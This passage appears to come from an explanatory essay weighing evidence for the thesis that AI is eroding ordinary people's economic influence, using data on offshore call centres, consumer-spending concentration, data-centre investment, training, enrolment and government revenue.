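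Cheaper service might also attract more business. In one study, AI assistance let support staff resolve 15% more problems an hour. A centre with a fixed number of problems to resolve would then need about 13% fewer people, but if lower prices brought in 15% more work, it could keep everyone. Fortune (2026) reported the argument that this is already happening in offshore call centres, as it has in radiology. But this reasoning doesn't apply to complaints that a chatbot settles entirely, because more of them would create no extra work for staff.

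The industry once aimed to employ 2.5 million workers in all kinds of outsourcing by 2028, but its best case is now 2.14 million. The old target was probably too ambitious regardless of AI's effects, because it required growth of almost 10% a year from about 1.9 million workers in 2025, when the industry was growing by 3.7%.

Call centres can shrink without dismissing many people. Contact Center Pipeline estimates that between 30% and 45% of the staff of an American centre leave every year. If 35 of a centre's 100 workers leave and it replaces only 30, it has cut its workforce by 5% without laying anyone off. Redundancy notices therefore don't include cuts of this kind, including any that AI causes.

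Revelio traced where people went after leaving call centres in middle-income countries. Only 10.8% of those who changed jobs moved into technical support, software and similar work, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half took other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less money. The growing office jobs mostly went to people who hadn't worked in the call centres, just as new jobs in American towns that lost their factories to Chinese imports mostly went to people other than the former factory workers. Some call-centre workers left by choice, so their pay cuts don't measure the cost of being displaced, but they do suggest that displaced workers can't count on finding better-paid work.

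### Who is buying

If people mattered less as customers, firms would sell increasingly to a small group of rich households, and eventually to one another. Moody's Analytics estimates that the richest tenth of American households already accounted for about half of consumer spending in 2024, up from roughly 36% three decades earlier. On that estimate, the average household in the top tenth spent about nine times as much as the average household in the other nine tenths.

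The government's Consumer Expenditure Survey, which asks households what they buy, puts the top tenth's share of spending at only about a quarter. That would mean they spend three times as much per household as everyone else, on average. Moody's gets a much higher share because it estimates spending indirectly, by subtracting saving from income, and it infers saving from changes in wealth. If a household earns $1 million and saves $600,000, it has spent $400,000, but if an analyst puts its saving at $300,000, its spending appears to be $700,000. The survey tends to understate spending, since few very rich households answer it and people forget much of what they buy. The true share is probably between the two, and neither method is precise enough to show a change of a percentage point or two in a single year.

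Even the higher estimate would be weak evidence of decoupling. Many households in the top tenth are there because two people earn good salaries, so an economy that depends on their spending still depends on people who work. The estimate would be stronger evidence if these households' money came increasingly from shares. Bernstein notes that the AI boom has pushed up share prices and that the poorer half of Americans own almost no shares. Spending from those gains would fall if the boom ended.

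Spending on data centres is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because firms are buying machines to run other machines. The economist Jason Furman calculated in 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of that year. That figure overstates the investment's contribution, because much of the equipment is imported and imports don't count towards GDP. A data centre that costs $10 billion and contains $7 billion of foreign chips adds only $3 billion to American output.

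Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) estimates that building data centres has so far raised GDP by about 0.3%, or roughly $90 billion, and that including the effect of higher share prices brings the increase to about 0.6%. American consumers spent nearly $21 trillion in 2025, so firms are still producing overwhelmingly for people. Most data centres also exist to serve human customers or the companies that sell to them.

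### Training and education

If the thesis is right, employers, students and governments will also invest less in skills that AI is about to make worthless. The fall in hiring of 22-to-25-year-olds fits this prediction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slower growth in entry-level jobs that rely on formal, written-down knowledge, and faster growth for experienced workers in jobs that rely on judgement gained through practice. But the entry-level result disappears once they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation.

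Some Danish employers have been paying to train their staff to use chatbots. Where employers also encouraged chatbot use and provided a company version, 93% of workers had used a chatbot, compared with about 40% where employers did nothing. Users who then changed occupation saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers' did. However, few users made such a move, and ambitious people may be more likely both to try a chatbot and to change jobs. The spending on training still suggests that these employers expect to keep needing their workers.

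Students seem to be changing subjects more than giving up on education. The National Student Clearinghouse counted slightly more US college students in autumn 2025 than a year earlier, but fewer in computer science. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of switch. Total enrolment is a poor guide to the value of skills, because people often go back to college when they can't find work. A fall in the wage premium for graduates, followed by cuts to school budgets in places with plenty of tax revenue, would be much better evidence for Drago and Laine's argument.

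### Telling a slump from a lasting loss

Weak hiring, a low labour share of income and spending concentrated among rich customers could all reflect a temporary slump, rising inequality or a lasting loss of economic influence. Later data would distinguish between these explanations better than any current figure.

| Measure | Temporary slump | Rising inequality | Lasting loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
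| Hiring in exposed jobs | Recovers when the economy does | Recovers for people with scarce skills | Stays low, and falls for experienced workers too |
| Labour share when unemployment is low | Rises again | Falls if profits grow, but may hold steady if top salaries do | Keeps falling |
| Pay when workers are scarce | Rises | Rises, mainly for scarce skills | Stops rising near the cost of using AI |
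| Government revenue | Dips, then recovers | Comes more from the rich | Comes less and less from people's work |

The labour share alone doesn't show whether a change reflects inequality or a lasting loss of human relevance. If a few dominant companies raised their prices, profits would take a larger part of income, but the companies would still need their staff and a strike could still shut them down. Government revenue is a more helpful measure. In 2024, about 84% of US federal revenue came from individual income and payroll taxes, and about 11% from taxes on company profits. Some of the income tax falls on investments, but most federal revenue still comes from what people earn.

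The most direct test is how far employers raise pay when they can't find enough workers. If AI could do the work, pay would stop rising once it neared the cost of the AI, as it would for the lorry drivers. So far there is little sign of this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only slight differences in how base pay had changed between jobs exposed to AI and those that weren't, though employers are slow to change salaries and the records leave out bonuses and shares.

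The Straits Times describes a bipartisan American bill and proposals from the Federal Communications Commission that would discourage companies from sending calls abroad. These measures could soon test whether customer service workers still have some leverage. They would if companies responded by hiring Americans and paying more to attract them. If companies bought AI instead, call centre workers in the Philippines would lose their jobs without Americans being hired to replace them.
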